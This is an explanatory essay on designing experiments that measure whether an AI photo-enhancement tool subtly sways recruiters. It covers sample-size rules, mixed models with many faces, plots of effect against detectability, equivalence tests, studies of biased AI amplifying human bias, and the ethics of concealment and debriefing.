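With n people in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided 5% test, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

n per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Effect size (d) | People per group |
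|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.118 | about 1,120 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,280 |

The second row uses the often-quoted correlation of r = 0.059 for subliminal advertising, converted with d = 2r / √(1 − r²). Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) gives 99 people per group for a d of 0.4 and 175 for 0.3, close to the 98 and 174 that the rule gives.

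Some evaluators cannot afford to recruit thousands of people. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) lists limited resources as one of six ways to justify a sample size, alongside calculations like this one. An evaluator with money for 500 people per group can use the rule in reverse and report that the study will reliably detect only effects of √(15.7/500) ≈ 0.18 or more. Readers then know that a null result is only weak evidence against an effect of 0.1.

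### Three kinds of photograph, four strengths

Random assignment matters even more when the effect is tiny. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, note that in large psychological data sets nearly everything correlates slightly with everything else, in some fields perhaps by as much as r = 0.10. That is equivalent to a d of 0.2, four times the evaluator's limit. Comparing applicants who chose to use the tool with applicants who didn't therefore couldn't separate such a small effect from existing differences between the groups, however many applicants there were.

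The software should instead pick one of three versions of each photograph at random: the original, an enhanced version, or a control with an equally large change that shouldn't make the face more attractive. The original should go through the same resizing and compression as the others so that file quality doesn't differ. Flipping the change upside down, which worked as a control for adversarial perturbations, would look absurd on a face, so the evaluator could alter the shirt and background until the perceptual-similarity score matches that of the enhanced version. Separate raters could then confirm that the applicant looks no better.

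Comparing the enhanced photographs with the originals measures the tool's total effect, which is what a regulator needs. Comparing them with the controls shows whether the beautification caused that effect. The evaluator has to make this second comparison directly, because even if the enhanced photographs differ significantly from the originals and the controls don't, the enhanced photographs and the controls may not differ significantly from each other.

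The evaluator should also test the enhancement at several strengths, such as half, one, two and four times the normal setting. This shows whether the effect grows with strength, as it did for Veerabadran and colleagues. The strongest setting also helps check the experiment, because if even a heavy filter leaves ratings unchanged, recruiters may not be looking at the photographs at all. But the evaluator shouldn't estimate the normal setting's effect by dividing the effect at four times the strength by four, because the attractiveness halo levels off and obvious editing can make recruiters trust an applicant less.

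### Many recruiters and many faces

Asking each recruiter to rate many applicants makes the study much cheaper. It produces more ratings, and a recruiter who sees both original and enhanced photographs acts as their own comparison, so differences between harsh and generous recruiters no longer blur the result. With half the photographs enhanced, the standard error (SE) of the effect is roughly:

SE² = 4σ²/(P × K) + τ²/P + ω²/F

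Here P recruiters each rate K applicants, and the study uses F different faces. The noise left in a single rating is σ, after accounting for how harsh the recruiter is and how strong the applicant is. The effect varies between recruiters by τ and between faces by ω, since the tool will suit some faces better than others.

Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1, half of their variance is leftover noise (σ² = 0.5), and the effect averages 0.1 but varies by 0.1 between recruiters and between faces. The study would then need about 140 recruiters if they all rate the same 20 applicants, but 3,140 if each gives only one rating.

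More ratings per recruiter shrink only the first term, so they help most when single ratings are noisy and recruiters respond to the tool in much the same way. The last term depends only on the number of faces. With seven faces, it is so large that no number of recruiters would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that this limit applies to many common designs. Researchers often overlook it. In one field the paper mentions, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets for them to respond to.

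Ignoring the faces in the analysis creates the opposite problem, false positives. The tool might have no effect on the average applicant but help some faces and hurt others, again by about 0.1. If 1,000 recruiters all rate the same six people, an analysis that treats only the recruiters as a sample will then find a significant effect roughly 40% of the time. The effect is real for those six people but isn't evidence of an effect on other applicants. Alvero's hiring experiment retouched only eight faces, so even many more participants would have left some doubt about whether the result applied to other faces.

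The remedy is to use many faces and to analyse the results with a mixed model, a regression that treats both the recruiters and the faces as samples from larger populations. Judd and colleagues show that giving each participant different targets (here, faces) always provides more statistical power than giving everyone the same ones, provided each person makes the same number of judgements. If 30 people make 15 judgements each, the study would need 450 targets instead of 15. Finding that many may be impractical, so they suggest a compromise of three blocks, each with ten people and its own 15 targets. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications also use new faces as well as new people, and often more faces than the original study.

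Averaging many answers also inflates the effect size, as it did with the perturbed omelettes. Brysbaert and Stevens reanalysed a priming experiment in which 1,020 people each responded to 420 words, and people responded about 16 milliseconds faster after related primes. The effect size d was 0.09 for single responses but 0.87 when each person's responses were averaged. With only 20 words per person, the averaged figure would have been 0.19. An evaluator should therefore report the effect on a single rating.

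Showing each recruiter a mix of enhanced and original faces also has drawbacks. Recruiters who see very smooth faces beside ordinary ones may become suspicious, and an enhanced face may make the next applicant look plainer, as highly attractive AI-generated faces seem to have done in Alvero's experiment. The measured difference would then combine a gain for one applicant with a loss for another. Real applications are also mixed, so this isn't exactly a flaw, but an extra group of recruiters who see only originals would help separate the two effects.

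With these assumptions, the evaluator could use a pool of 240 applicants and have each recruiter rate 24 of them, four in each of the six versions (original, control and four strengths). About 1,050 recruiters would be enough to detect a d of 0.05. If each recruiter gave only one rating, the study would need six groups of 6,280, or nearly 38,000 recruiters. The size of this reduction depends on guesses about how much the effect varies, so a pilot study should check those first.

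### Plotting the effect against detectability

Testing recruiters' ability to spot the enhancement would alert them to it, so a separate group has to take the forced-choice test. These people should have similar hiring experience and see the same photographs beside the same CVs. The researchers tell them that software enhanced some of the photographs and have them label each one "altered" or "unaltered". If 500 people judge 24 photographs each, each version will get about 2,000 answers, roughly enough to show that d′ is below 0.1 if people can't tell the difference. The researchers still give the recruiters in the main experiment a funnel debriefing at the end, to find out what they noticed while reading CVs.

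The evaluator can then plot the effect on ratings against detectability, with one point for each strength. In *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024) argue that researchers should use such curves and stop excluding people who seem aware of the stimulus, or trials in which they seem aware of it. The curves don't require a stimulus that a whole group detects at exactly chance, which they argue is largely a matter of luck to find because people differ so much.

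Here are three invented results for the photo tool, with effects in standard deviations:

| Setting | Detectability (d′) | Effect, result A | Effect, result B | Effect, result C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Normal | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Double | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Four times | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

In result A, the effect is always a fifth of the detectability, so it disappears where people can't see the enhancement. The claim that the tool works unseen would fail. In result B, the points lie on a different line:

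effect = 0.05 + 0.2 × d′

The 0.05 is the intercept, the effect that the line predicts for an enhancement with a d′ of zero. *Activation by Marginally Perceptible ("Subliminal") Stimuli* (Greenwald, Klinger and Schuh, 1995) introduced this method in 20 experiments with 2,026 people. It took an intercept significantly above zero as evidence that undetected stimuli had an effect.

The intercept can be too high for two reasons. First, noise in the measured d′ flattens the line, which raises the intercept. If half the variation in measured d′ were noise, result A would appear to have an intercept of about 0.08. This error is serious when each point is one person with a short test, but minor when each point averages 2,000 answers. Second, the true relationship may be a curve that rises steeply from zero and then levels off, as the halo does, and a straight line fitted to such a curve will cross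 the axis too high. The evaluator should therefore also compare results directly at the weakest setting. Results A and B differ by 0.05 at that setting, which is nearly three standard errors in the study with 1,050 recruiters.

In result C, the effect falls as smoothing increases from the normal setting, while detectability keeps rising. Schmidt and colleagues favour this pattern, called a double dissociation, because it doesn't require an awareness test that can detect every trace of perception. It would not prove that noticing the smoothing causes the fall, because a face smoothed to four times the normal strength may just look worse.

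Meyen's stricter test requires the effect to have a higher d′ than detection. The weakest setting in results B and C barely passes, with a d′ of 0.06 for the effect and 0.05 for detection, and no study of this size could confirm such a small difference. A photo tool may well fail this test and still influence recruiters without their noticing, because people reading CVs are not looking for retouched skin.

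### What a null result can show

If the ratings don't differ significantly, an equivalence test can show whether the data rule out effects as large as the limit or larger. The evaluator calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks whether all of it lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end. A minimum-effect test uses the same interval to check whether an effect is larger than the limit. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* covers how to plan studies for both tests.

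| 90% interval for the effect | Conclusion with a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.13 | Large enough to matter |
| 0.02 to 0.08 | Probably real, but possibly too small to matter |
| −0.03 to 0.03 | Too small to matter |
| −0.04 to 0.12 | Undecided |

This test gives different results for two earlier null findings. For light retouching, the 90% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.14 points on the 7-point scale, so the result is undecided with a limit of 0.1 points. For the milder news headlines, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.15 points, which is within a d of 0.1. By that standard, the softer wording had too small an effect to matter, but the test could not show this with a limit of 0.05. Neither team chose these limits, so the comparison only illustrates the method.

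If the true effect is exactly zero, showing that it is negligible, meaning below a chosen limit, takes slightly more people than detecting an effect as large as that limit. With one rating per person, each group needs 17.1 divided by the square of the limit, or about 1,710 people for a limit of 0.1. If the true effect is 0.05, each group needs about 4,950 people for the same limit.

Before collecting data, the evaluator should publish its choice of main outcome, limit, mixed model and most important comparison, which here is the normal setting against the original. Six versions allow 15 comparisons, and even if the tool did nothing, at least one would be significant more than a third of the time. The plan should also state that recruiters who notice the enhancement will stay in the analysis.

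### When does a tiny effect matter?

Götz and colleagues argue that psychologists should take small effects seriously because they can become important across many people or over time. Primbs and colleagues reply that researchers have to show this case by case, or the argument becomes an excuse for calling any effect important. They criticise a favourite example, the correlation of 0.03 between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack, with an analogy to bulletproof vests. A vest does almost nothing for the average wearer, because hardly anyone gets shot, but it helps a great deal when someone is shot.

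The photo tool is rather like the vest. Most applicants are well above or well below the cut-off, so a slightly better photograph changes nothing for them. About 2 in every 100 users get an interview they would otherwise have missed, and for those two the effect is as large as possible. A small average shift therefore matters much more where many decisions are close than where recruiters have a clear favourite.

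A small effect can add up with repetition. Someone who sends 50 applications with a 10% chance each can expect 5 interviews, or 5.9 with an 11.9% chance. But this calculation assumes that the fiftieth recruiter responds like the first. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues list things that can make a small effect grow, such as repetition and knock-on effects, and things that can cancel it, such as people getting used to a stimulus, pushing back against it or returning to their usual state. Recruiters who see flawless skin all day may stop being impressed by it, and employers may stop asking for photographs.

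### Bias that grew over 300 trials

The best experimental evidence that an AI system's influence can build up comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Its experiments had 1,401 participants in total.

Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers then called 65% of new groups "more sad". The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When the faces don't predict the answer well, a classifier can improve its score by choosing the more common answer more often. When trained on completely random answers with the same 3-point bias, it answered "more sad" every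 time, but when trained on nearly perfect answers, it didn't exaggerate the bias.

Another 50 people then did the task with this AI. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. People gave these answers before seeing the AI's view of those faces, so they weren't copying it and had apparently learned its bias. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change, although the interval includes a rise of up to about 3 percentage points. When Glickman and Sharot told people that the AI's answers came from a person, the share of "more sad" answers still rose, but only to 55.3%.

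In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. One algorithm was accurate, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one was noisy. With the biased algorithm, people's estimates rose by about 2 points (d = 0.28). In a follow-up with only that algorithm, participants' bias grew by about a point per block. People said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was about equal, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.19 to 0.17 standardised units. This is decent evidence that people underestimate a biased system's influence relative to an accurate one's, but it doesn't show that they thought the biased system had no influence.

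The third experiment is the closest to photo enhancement because, unlike the first two, it involved no right answers or advice. People only saw a skewed set of faces, as a recruiter does when a tool smooths everyone's skin. The faces were pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 85% of them showed White men. People chose a White man as the likeliest financial manager in 32.4% of trials before seeing the pictures and in 38.2% afterwards. The choices of a control group who looked at fractals hardly changed.

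These results support accumulation, but within limits. By the last block of the first experiment, people had moved most of the way from 50% to the AI's 65%, so the bias could not have kept growing at that rate for long. Without an AI, people's initial bias faded with practice, a counteracting process of the kind Anvari's team describes. The loop also ran only once, from people to AI to people, and nobody trained a second AI on the more biased answers. Glickman and Sharot say it is still unknown whether the bias lasts. An evaluator of the photo tool could test this by inviting recruiters back a week later to rate only original photographs.

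### From the laboratory to the job market

Several steps separate a rating experiment from a claim about the job market, and the effect can shrink at each one. Anvari and colleagues ask researchers to spell out such steps so that others can test them.

Suppose the experiment finds a d of 0.1, but half of that disappears when recruiters have interviews to plan and long CVs to read. The remaining 0.05 would mean about 90 extra interviews per 10,000 users instead of 190. And if every applicant uses the tool and it raises all their ratings equally, nobody gains an advantage. Multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of applicants in the country would account for neither possibility.

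Evidence from other hiring experiments doesn't fill the gap. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs with biased AI recommendations. When the bias was severe, participants followed the AI's choices around 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). AI can greatly influence hiring decisions, but these participants saw an explicit recommendation, which is a much stronger influence than smoother skin.

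A job platform could test the last steps directly by switching the tool on for a random half of applicants and counting interviews. Distinguishing an interview rate of 10.9% from one of 10% would take about 18,000 applicants in each half, far too many for a laboratory but plausible for a large platform. The experiment would also cause real people to lose interviews.

### Consent when the study depends on concealment

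Recruiters can't give fully informed consent to a study of whether they notice enhanced photographs, because a full explanation would tell them what to look for. Ethics committees generally accept some concealment when the risk is low, the question is worth answering, and researchers can't answer it openly. They expect researchers to explain everything afterwards.

Withholding information is easier to defend than lying. Glickman and Sharot had approval from University College London's ethics committee and informed consent from every participant, but they misled two of their groups about whether the answers came from a person or an AI. They needed the lie to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the label. The photo study needs no lie, since the consent form can truthfully say that the researchers varied some details of the profiles and will explain which ones at the end. The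 people in the photographs must also agree, both to the editing and to having strangers rate them.

The funnel debriefing has to come before the evaluator explains the study, since the explanation gives away the answers. The evaluator can then show each recruiter an original and an enhanced photograph side by side, explain why the study hid the difference, and offer to delete their data. If each recruiter had seen only one version, these deletions could bias the result in the same way as dropping people who noticed. When every recruiter sees all six versions, a deletion removes ratings of all six.

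An explanation may not undo the influence. In the autocomplete experiments, telling people about the assistant's bias right after they wrote didn't detectably reduce the shift in their opinions. If recruiters leave the study with a slightly higher standard for how an applicant should look, they will judge the next real applicant more harshly. The evaluator could check for this by asking them to rate a few more original photographs after the explanation and comparing these ratings with their earlier ones.

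The platform experiment is harder to justify. Applicants could agree to a random choice of whether the tool edits their photograph, but their competitors would not have agreed to the experiment. A reasonable substitute is to get applicants' permission and pay working recruiters to reassess the applications for a job that an employer has already filled. The CVs and the recruiters would be real, and nobody would lose an interview.
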